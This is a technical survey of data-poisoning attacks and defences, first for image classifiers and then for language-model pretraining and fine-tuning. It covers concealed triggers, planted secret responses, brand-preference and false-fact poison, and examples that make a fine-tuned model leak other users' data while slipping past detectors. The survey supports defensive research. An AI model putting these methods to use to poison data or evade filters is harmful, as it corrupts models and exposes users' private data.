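If an attacker changes each pixel in a photograph by at most eight brightness levels, the photograph looks ordinary to a person, and a filter that compares pixels has little evidence of tampering. The photograph can still stand out inside a neural network, because the attacker chose the changes to shift its features or its gradient. Most defences against constrained poisoning look for traces of that shift, so they work only if the attack leaves them. Other defences limit how much any one sample can influence the model, whatever it looks like.

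### Features that contradict the label

Feature collision gives a photograph of a frog the features of an aeroplane but keeps the label "frog". Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, filter out such images by comparing labels. For each training image, the defender uses a trained network to find the $k$ images with the most similar features, and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. The poisoned frog is discarded because most of the images with similar features are labelled "aeroplane".

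$k$ should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, to keep the poisoned frogs from outnumbering the aeroplanes among the $k$ nearest neighbours. The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so Peri and colleagues recommend a large $k$, one to two times the number of images per class. The filter often failed when the target's class was much smaller than the others, but copying its images until all classes were the same size fixed this.

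The tests included only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Against feature collision, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack then failed. Against Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poison, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. Accuracy stayed at about 94%. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from their class average in feature space, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope images but only 395 of the feature collision images.

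A real aeroplane falsely labelled "frog" also has a different label from its neighbours, so requiring correct labels doesn't remove this trace. The filter relies on poison being scarce. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) tested it on a network frozen except for its last layer, which the victim trained on 500 images. About 70 of these (14%) were poisoned, so $k$ would have to exceed 140, but each class had only 50 clean images. Averaged over four networks, 66% of the Bullseye Polytope attacks and 48% of the gradient-matching attacks that had worked without a defence still succeeded, compared with 8% for feature collision.

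De Gaspari and colleagues propose checking the label at every depth of the network instead of only near the end. They summarize each image by the mean and variance of the values at each batch normalization layer, and discard the image if this summary is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. They reason that successful poison has to move towards the target's class at all depths. After this filter, about 3–4% of the same attacks succeeded, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The method needs a pretrained network, and the attacks in these tests weren't designed to evade it.

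### Poison that stands out within its class

A mislabelled backdoor leaves a different trace. If an attacker adds a patch to pictures of cats and labels them "dog", the class "dog" contains two groups, real dogs and cats with a patch. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes how to separate them. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains the procedure, the defender trains a network on all the data, poison included, and calculates the average feature vector $\bar R_y$ of each class. The next step is to find the direction $v$ in which the class's features vary most. Each image gets the score

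$$s_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R_y)^{\top}v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its feature vector, and the defender discards the images with the highest scores. If the two groups are far apart, $v$ points from one to the other and the poison scores high. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poison, and the error on images with the trigger fell to within 1% of a clean network's.

Correct labels can remove this trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poison that carries correct labels and shows no visible trigger. The defender knew which class was poisoned, and 100 of its 800 images were poison. The threshold was loose enough to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the filter still found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. The poisoned images were real members of the class, and their features were too close to those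 of the clean images for the filter to separate them.

Some clean-label attacks are easier to spot. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that spectral signatures lowered the success of gradient matching from 45% to 10% on networks trained from scratch, while reducing accuracy by two percentage points. But on the small fine-tuning set used by De Gaspari and colleagues, 66% of gradient-matching attacks still succeeded against the same defence, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, so it was discarding mostly useful images.

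### Poison that resembles known poison

A defender who has already identified a few poisoned images can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has inspected 22 CIFAR-10 training images and found two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. This is far too little data to train a classifier on. SAGE therefore trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then scores each unverified image $i$ by its similarity to the verified set $G$:

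$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours the most similar images. If the two poisoned images have a combined weight of 3 and the 20 clean ones have a combined weight of 2, the score is 0.6. SAGE discards every image that scores 0.5 or more.

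SAGE lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0% and that of gradient matching from 95% to 5% when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. In the gradient-matching test it removed 897 images on average, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%.

The gradient-matching result needs some caution, because the defended training runs may have differed in more than the images removed. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.9%, which the loss of about 400 clean images out of 49,500 can hardly explain. In the same test, accuracy fell as much with Deep k-NN, the neighbour-checking filter, which removed only 225 images. Deep k-NN also reduced the attack's success to 10%, even though it left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place. Some other difference in the training runs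 could therefore account for part of the drop in attack success too.

SAGE doesn't rely on the labels of unverified images, but it does rely on poisoned images resembling each other, which no realism constraint guarantees. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poison more varied, though each image would then be less effective. They don't test this. The two verified poisoned images may also be hard to get. In an earlier study they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poison that altered images without changing their labels.

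*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* reports that attacks optimized to be hard to detect got past the best existing defences for regression models. The paper's defence, BayesClean, outperforms them when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned points is significant.

### Isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues look for poisoned images while the network is training. They observed that few of the images in a gradient-matching attack are needed for it to succeed. In one example with 500 poisoned images, about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed, and it failed without them. With a perturbation bound, the attacker can give only some images a gradient close to that of the mislabelled target. As training proceeds, the gradients of these images move away from those of their own class and also differ from one another, because each image started from a different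 photograph.

The defence, EPIc, works in four steps:

1. It trains normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. In each class, it picks a set of representative images, chosen so that every image has a representative with a similar gradient.
3. It assigns every image to the closest representative and discards any representative that has only itself.
4. It continues training and repeats the selection every few passes.

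The share of images that serve as representatives controls how strict the defence is. At 10%, EPIc lowered the success of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. On a frozen network, EPIc lowered the success of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy for a victim with 50,000 images. Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor, was harder to stop. Its success fell from 79% to 12%, and accuracy fell by six percentage points.

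How much accuracy the victim loses depends on how much data they can spare. With the 500 fine-tuning images used by De Gaspari and colleagues, EPIc stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the milder settings and below 33% at the strictest. In the from-scratch tests by Han and colleagues, EPIc discarded about 20,000 of 50,000 images. Only about 60 of those were poisoned, whereas discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images. This fits the claim that only a few poisoned images matter, although the caution about those training runs also applies here.

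EPIc depends on the perturbation bound. Without it, an attacker could insert two mislabelled copies of the target, and because their gradients would always match, neither would be isolated. Under the bound, an attacker who knows about EPIc has to find poisoned images whose gradients stay close to each other during training. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of computation, but they tested only poison that wasn't designed to evade their defence. Their theorem limits how far the loss during training can drift from what it would be when training on all the data, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack fails.

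### Making small changes matter less

Some defences keep all the images and change how the network learns from them. One approach is strong augmentation, such as mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, or CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to area. With either method, the network rarely receives the attacker's pixel pattern intact. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, found that both substantially weakened poisoning without reducing accuracy. Against backdoors, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9%.

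Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against attackers who adapted to it, and report that it remained effective. This matters because gradient matching had recovered most of its success against random flips and crops once the attacker planned for them. Augmentation probably helps less against false labels on unaltered photographs, because half an aeroplane labelled "frog" is still misleading, while half of a finely tuned pixel pattern may no longer work.

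Adversarial training changes the pixels of training images to maximize the network's loss, and trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. This makes its features less sensitive to small changes, including the attacker's. When Peri and colleagues used such a network against the Convex Polytope attack, 98.6% of the attacks failed, but average accuracy dropped from 94% to 85%.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to poisoning. During training, the defender creates poison and adds it to the batches so that the network learns to resist it. This prepares the network for small changes, but larger ones can still succeed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the mildest setting reduced gradient matching's success rate to 4% when the attacker could change pixels by up to eight levels, but only to 35% with 16 levels. The strictest setting stopped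 all the attacks in both cases and lowered accuracy by about four points.

### Limiting the gradient of every sample

According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), poisoned samples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and gradients that point in different directions. DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy, limits the first of these. For a batch of $B$ samples with gradients $g_i$, it replaces the average gradient with

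$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big\}+\text{random noise}\right).$$

Clipping limits each sample's gradient to length $C$, and the added noise hides small contributions. If $C$ is 1, a poisoned sample with a gradient of length 100 counts no more than a clean one with a gradient of length 1.

DP-SGD, which clips each sample's gradient and adds noise, doesn't require the poison to be realistic. Clipping limits the very large gradients that extreme inputs produce, which are one of the main advantages of unconstrained poisoning. It is less effective against many poisoned samples whose ordinary gradients all point in the same direction. In the gradient-shaping experiments, DP-SGD reduced the damage from indiscriminate attacks, mitigated targeted attacks that used one poisoned sample, and made targeted attacks that used several harder. It failed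 against one very strong indiscriminate attack, which the gradient-shaping paper describes as unrealistic.

The table compares defences against gradient matching in tests by Yang and colleagues. The attacker changed pixel values by up to eight levels in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the victim models trained from scratch for 40 passes through the data.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Training time |
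|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.5 | 15 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 21 | 91.9 | 2 h 25 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.1 | 40 minutes |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 70.3 | 16 minutes |
| Training on added poison, middle setting | 1 | 90.7 | 2 h 2 min |
| EPIc, 10% representatives | 2.7 | 90.9 | 22 minutes |

Deep k-NN hardly helps against gradient matching, because the attack doesn't require the poison to have the target's features. DP-SGD stops the attack but makes the network much less accurate. With 200 passes, accuracy was 81%, compared with 95% without a defence.

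### Counting votes

All these defences could fail against an untried attack. Robustness certificates rule out such failures, up to a stated number of changes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based on the sample's content, so one inserted sample can affect only one model.

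Suppose 25 models classify a photograph, and 16 vote "cat", 7 "dog" and 2 "frog". In the worst case, each poisoned sample lands in a different part and changes one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. After four such changes the vote is 12 to 11 and "cat" still wins. After five it is 11 to 12. The prediction is therefore safe against any four insertions or deletions. In general, if the leading class has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the prediction is safe against $k$ changes when

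$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1.$$

This argument holds regardless of what the poison looks like or how the attacker labels it. A replacement counts as two changes, so the cat prediction is safe against two replacements. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

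Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more changes than half the number of models, so certifying more than 500 insertions requires more than 1,000 models. Splitting the training set among that many models leaves each with fewer than 60 digits. That is often enough to learn to classify digits, but not photographs like those in CIFAR-10, where the models' predictions differ more and the vote margins are smaller.

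Sparse data make this worse. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to a network of linked documents. Dividing the links into more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a model that ignores links. When the attacker could poison both links and labels, this happened above about ten parts.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned samples any learner can withstand is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean samples needed to learn the right answer. If this is true, better voting schemes may not add much, because voting is already within a constant factor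 of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few samples as possible.

### Stronger guarantees when only labels can change

The vote count assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for attackers who can change only labels. If changing each of the 25 models' votes in the example takes at least six false labels, overturning the result takes at least 30 instead of five.

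To find out how many false labels a model needs, they use very wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models that mathematicians can analyse exactly. With strong regularisation, a two-class prediction for a test image $t$ reduces to the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(x_i,t),$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 and $Q$ measures how similar the network considers two images. Training has turned into a weighted vote of the labels, so the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −2, the total is 7, and flipping the first label lowers it to −3. One false label is enough. With more classes the calculation is longer, but for a single model it remains exact.

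On CIFAR-10, ten models certified the median correctly classified image against 219 false labels, while 1,000 models certified it against only 173. A single model trained on all 50,000 labels could certify some images against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the data, whereas the voting method by Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500. Dividing the data can therefore lose robustness that a single model already has. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues used image features learned beforehand without labels. The certificates also don't cover an attacker who can alter even one pixel.

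### Solving for the worst attack

Sosnin and colleagues certify standard training without votes or infinitely wide networks. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each sample records whether the attacker has changed it. The solver tracks the harm done by the worst attack it has found and an upper bound on the harm any attack could do. When these are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

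They define two kinds of attacker. With bounded changes, the attacker may alter up to $n$ samples within

$$\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\tilde y_i-y_i|\le\nu.$$

Setting $\nu=0$ gives an attacker who makes small changes to inputs and leaves the labels alone, and $\varepsilon=0$ gives one who changes only labels. With arbitrary replacement, the attacker swaps up to $n$ samples for any others in the permitted range of inputs:

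$$\tilde D=(D\setminus S)\cup\tilde S,\qquad |S|=|\tilde S|\le n.$$

Arbitrary replacement is harder to certify than bounded changes, which it includes as long as the altered inputs stay in the permitted range. The solver requires limits on every quantity that appears during training. If an attacker could replace any sample with anything, those limits would be so wide that the resulting ceiling would be far too high. Sosnin and colleagues therefore represent the $n$ inserted samples separately, which keeps the limits for the clean samples tight.

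All the models in these tests were single linear layers. For arbitrary replacement, the attacker could replace eight of the 80 training examples, which were flowers described by four measurements each. For bounded changes, the attacker could shift the labels of 50 out of 320 diabetes patients, and the worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. The tests used different datasets for the two kinds of attack, so the results don't show how much a bound reduces the worst possible damage. Each guarantee also holds for only one starting point and one order of the training samples.

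### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore has the models vote on each token before any of them continues. A passage's certificate is the weakest of its tokens' certificates. The paper distinguishes stability, the guarantee that no token can change, from validity, the guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

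Validity is easier to guarantee than an unchanged winner. If the earlier vote of 16, 7 and 2 were for three possible next words, five poisoned samples would be enough to change the winner. A harmful fourth word that started with no votes would need to take nine from the leader to win outright, which would leave the leader and the runner-up with seven each.

The largest test used 50,000 examples to train models to choose among 150 software tools. The researchers split the examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change the outcome of the vote. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But one answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, though running the models in parallel on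 many processors would shorten this. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54%.

Free-form text is harder to protect. The researchers split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and fine-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. A vote among 20 models can certify a token against at most nine changes to the data. With plain voting, only 10–46% of first tokens were stable against nine changes. Against five changes, the guarantee covered the first one or two tokens on average. Adding a run-off vote between the two leading tokens raised the share of first tokens stable against nine changes to 42–62%. These certificates cover the fine-tuning data and require no assumption about poison in pretraining.

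Voting also helped far beyond the certified range. When an attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, it succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time when several models voted.

### What a guarantee against any poison costs

Whether the filters and EPIc work depends on how the attacker made the poison. Deep k-NN works only if the poison is scarce, EPIc requires a limit on how far each image can move, and SAGE requires the poison to resemble known examples. Among these defences, a realism requirement clearly helped the attacker only against spectral signatures, because correct labels removed the trace that the filter relies on. Label certificates hold only if every input is unaltered. DP-SGD doesn't depend on whether the poison is realistic, but it failed against a strong enough attack.

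Only voting and the certificates for arbitrary replacement guarantee protection against any poison, up to a stated number of samples. That number is small on hard tasks. On CIFAR-10 it is nine insertions, or 0.018% of the training set, while the checkerboard backdoor used 20 images and gradient matching used 500. To protect against those attacks at their usual strength, a defender has to either rely on methods without a guarantee or train enough models to widen the certified range, which leaves each model less data to learn from.

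## Natural-looking poison in language model training

The perturbation bounds that researchers use for images don't carry over to text. An attacker who edits a sentence has to replace, add or delete whole tokens, and a reader can see each change. Limits on text therefore have to define what counts as normal to a reader or a program, which can be done in several ways.

### Four properties of natural text

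Suppose a developer collects text for a model that answers cooking questions. "Natural" could mean that the text is fluent, true, on topic or free of odd strings. In these invented examples, the first text has all four properties and each of the others lacks one.

| Text | Fluent | True | On topic | No odd strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
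| Water high in mountains boil at lower the temperature. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Water boils at a higher temperature high in the mountains. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A violin has four strings. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains. qz7%kk | yes | yes | yes | no |

Some texts, such as "Gas hobs are nicer to cook on than electric ones", are opinions, so a developer can require them to be harmless but not true. One such sentence would have very little effect on a model, but thousands of similar ones could give it a preference for gas. Checking each text separately is therefore not enough to show that a collection is harmless.

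The first and third examples differ by one word in ten. A limit on the number of changed words would allow this edit, even though the edit reverses the meaning. The same limit would rule out "On a high peak, a pot comes to the boil at fewer degrees", which keeps the meaning but shares few words with the original. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text", and instead propose four kinds of constraint: the edited text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original, and doesn't look edited. Whether text looks edited depends on context. If a Shakespeare sonnet began "Am I gonna compare thee", the meaning would survive, but a reader would suspect a change.

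Such constraints make attacks much harder. When Morris and colleagues tightened a synonym-swapping attack's limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgment more closely, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of the altered reviews. They also disagreed with the original label for 28% of them, compared with 11% for unaltered reviews.

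Both papers study attacks on already trained models, where the attacker has to alter a given text. Someone who poisons a training set can instead write new text that doesn't have to stay close to an original. This makes natural-looking poison much easier to produce, unless the attack only works with particular tokens.

### Poison that never mentions its target

An early attack on text classifiers needed particular tokens. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a film review classifier label any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. The obvious method is to add negative sentences about the film with the label "positive". Fifty of these, in a training set of 67,439 examples, made the classifier mislabel every negative test sentence containing the title. But a defender who notices the errors can search the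 training set for the title and delete the poison.

Wallace and colleagues therefore removed the title from the poison. Like MetaPoison, their method averages over several surrogate models, but it looks only one training step ahead:

1. It starts with a negative sentence that contains the title.
2. It uses the slope of the attacker's loss to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for a position in the sentence.
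3. It calculates how a training step on each edited sentence would change the classifier's loss on sentences about the film, and keeps the best replacement.
4. It repeats this until no token from the title is left.

With 50 poisoned sentences, the model classified 49% of the negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

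The attack also affected models that produce text, but it needed more poison. With 150 poisoned examples added to about 50,000 online comments, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. A translation system trained with a similar number of poisoned examples translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, though those examples could still contain the word "coffee".

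The poison was still unnatural without the title. One sentence, labeled "positive", contains the words "a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". The sentence isn't fluent, and as far as a reader can make sense of it, the label is wrong.

A program can look for such sentences by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

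$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences by perplexity. The 622 highest-ranked sentences (9%) included 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, compared with the four or five expected in a random selection. Perplexity was a weak clue because film critics also write many unusual sentences. Ranking the sentences by how close their features were to those of the misclassified test sentences worked better, placing 42 of the 50 within the first 1,555. However, a defender can only use this method after noticing the errors and working out which phrase causes them.

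### A response that the training text does not contain

In indirect poisoning, the behaviour the model learns never appears in the training text. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, used it during pretraining to trace datasets. To find out whether somebody has trained a language model on a dataset, its owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short, random secret response. The owner then adds poison that should make any model trained on the data complete the prompt with the response.

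Gradient matching produces the poison, as in *Witches' Brew*, but the target is the secret prompt and response instead of a mislabelled image. Tokens can't change gradually, so the search adjusts the probability of every possible token at each position, then draws actual tokens from these probabilities at the end.

In the main tests, Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 poisoned texts of 256 tokens for each secret and repeated them until they made up 0.003% of all training tokens, or 150,000 tokens in a corpus of 5 billion. In one test, the poisoning still worked at 0.001%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

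To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $L$ the number of secret response tokens and $T$ the number of hits. Because the owner chose the response at random, a model that never trained on the data has a chance of $\ell/V$ of a hit on each token. The probability of at least $t$ hits is therefore

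$$\Pr(T\ge t)=\sum_{j=t}^{L}\binom{L}{j}\Big(\frac{\ell}{V}\Big)^{j}\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\Big)^{L-j}.$$

The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so with $\ell=20$ the chance of a hit is about 0.04%. Three hits out of five would happen by chance about seven times in 10 billion tests. With four secrets of five tokens each, the result for a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a probability of about $10^{-55}$ if the model hadn't trained on the data. The test needs only the model's most likely tokens, which some commercial services reveal.

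Models learned the secret more strongly when the training text contained it, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. The indirect version avoids that block, and its effect persisted after further training on a billion tokens of clean text. For a five-token response, the share of secret tokens that appeared among the model's top 20 predictions was 20% for the smallest model (135 million parameters), 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for the largest, both before and after the clean training.

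An owner who doesn't know the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can still plant a secret. When the suspect model's tokenizer differed from the owner's, 59% of the secret tokens were among the model's top 20 predictions, but the exact probability calculation no longer applied.

The complete secret does not appear in the training text, but pieces of it can. The sample of poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print contains "evolvedHop Walter", which is also how their secret sequence ends. The sample is an obvious jumble of words and fragments, and an existing text-quality classifier rated all of the poison as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise it and rely on the size of the corpus to keep it hidden. A developer who removes low-quality text before training would probably also remove the poison, so in its present form the method works best against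 developers who filter little.

### Brand preferences in three formats

An attacker can make a model favour one company over another by writing the claim in ordinary sentences, without optimized tokens. In 2026, researchers tested this by pretraining language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that contained such claims. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 20 short question-and-answer exchanges in which the answer praised the chosen company. The sentences are fluent and contain no odd strings, but they present unsupported claims as facts.

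Each exchange appears in three formats. The first labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant", as in a chat with an AI model, which makes it easy to filter. The second uses "Q" and "A". The third has no labels, so the answer follows the question as in ordinary prose.

The researchers then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, first straight after pretraining and again after the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. The table gives the difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

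| Parameters | Pretrained: chat labels | Pretrained: Q and A | Pretrained: no labels | Fine-tuned: chat labels | Fine-tuned: Q and A | Fine-tuned: no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
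| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Poison without chat labels affected the pretrained model almost as much as poison with them, shifting it by 18.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters. A filter that searches for chat labels would therefore miss poison that is about as effective.

After fine-tuning, the effect of the unlabelled poison on the largest model had disappeared (−0.3 points). Natural-looking poison can thus strongly affect a pretrained model yet leave no measurable preference in the assistant that people use. Developers who build directly on the pretrained model would still be exposed.

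Part of the drop could come from the question format. The researchers tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but tested all the fine-tuned models in a chat format. For unlabelled poison, the question format therefore changed along with the model. The format change can't explain most of the drop, because the effect of poison with chat labels also fell, from 19.0 points to 2.6, even though its question format hardly changed.

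It is less clear that unlabelled poison fades faster than the other kinds. The gap between 2.6 and −0.3 points is small for an average over three pairs, and in the two smallest models the unlabelled poison had the largest remaining effect. The amount of poison mattered little after fine-tuning. With chat labels, a poison share of 0.001% shifted the largest model by 11.2 points after pretraining and by 2.3 points after fine-tuning. A hundred times as much poison had nearly the same effect after fine-tuning.

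The secrets in *Winter Soldier* survived further training much better. One likely reason is that a prompt of 256 random tokens never comes up again, so later training is unlikely to change the response to it. Fine-tuning for conversation changes how a model answers questions in general. The two experiments also used different kinds of further training, so their results aren't directly comparable.

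### False statements in fluent text

Text that reads normally can also change a model's answers if it states false facts. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on text with false statements. One model correctly answered "puck" to a question before this training and "ball" afterward. The higher the share of false statements, the more answers changed. Answers often stayed stable for a long period, then quickly switched to the false one. When all the statements about a fact were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

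Researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that put patients at risk, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US health agency.

Perplexity does not help detect fluent falsehoods and can even be misleading. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examined false passages, written by another language model, that an attacker plants among the documents a language model looks up while answering. Perplexity separated these passages from genuine text less well than guessing would. The paper's explanation is that falsity "is not a property any surface statistic measures". The passages never enter the model's training data, but the same should hold for false passages that do, since the filter scores the same kind of text.

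*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar pattern in training data that developers might use to improve their models' benchmark scores. The poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones on all three tasks. On a tweet sentiment task, the poisoned inputs had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for genuine tweets. A filter that discarded the least predictable inputs, while removing at most 5% of the clean data, caught 2.8% of the poison on a general knowledge test and none on the other two tasks.

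Filtering out unusually predictable text would have worked better here. On the two tasks where the usual filter caught nothing, a randomly chosen poisoned input had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. But a defender would have to know in advance whether the poison is more or less predictable than clean text, and an attacker could write less predictable text.

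### Ordinary examples that filters miss

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for developers to screen every example, even with a program that needs a fair amount of compute. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested such screening on data from the public. Some companies fine-tune their models on conversations collected from users. An attacker who contributes a few examples can make the finished model more likely to reveal other people's contributions.

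Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on a certain topic, such as matrices, with a suitable question. Nothing in the example has to be false, ungrammatical or out of place in a mathematics dataset. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions like those in its training data, including ones that other people submitted. With 50 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from a model with 14 billion parameters, up from 2.4%.

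Furukawa and Oprea then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three anomaly detectors. They applied each detector to the instructions, the responses, and both together, flagging the most unusual 2%. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example.

The usual summary of such tests is the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and the recall $R$ is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The best result was 0.378, from a detector that read only the responses. It found 39% of the poison, and 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Five of the ten set-ups found no poison at all, and the language model found 4%.

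One other detector had a recall of 40% when it read only the instructions, but it found only about two poisoned instructions. It flagged roughly 100 instructions in total, with a precision of 2%. These figures imply that the test included only about five distinct poisoned instructions. There were so few because the researchers had removed duplicates beforehand.

These detectors search for anything unusual and use no information about the attack. A defender who knew about the attack could do better, because the poisoned instructions follow a fixed template that a simple text search would find. The attacker could respond by varying the wording.

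Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking fine-tuning text can pass on a preference, and that a defender can't filter out the poison even when they know exactly how it entered the dataset. The attack worked across different models and targets. It also survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every example, so the preference can't have depended on a particular odd phrase that a filter could delete.

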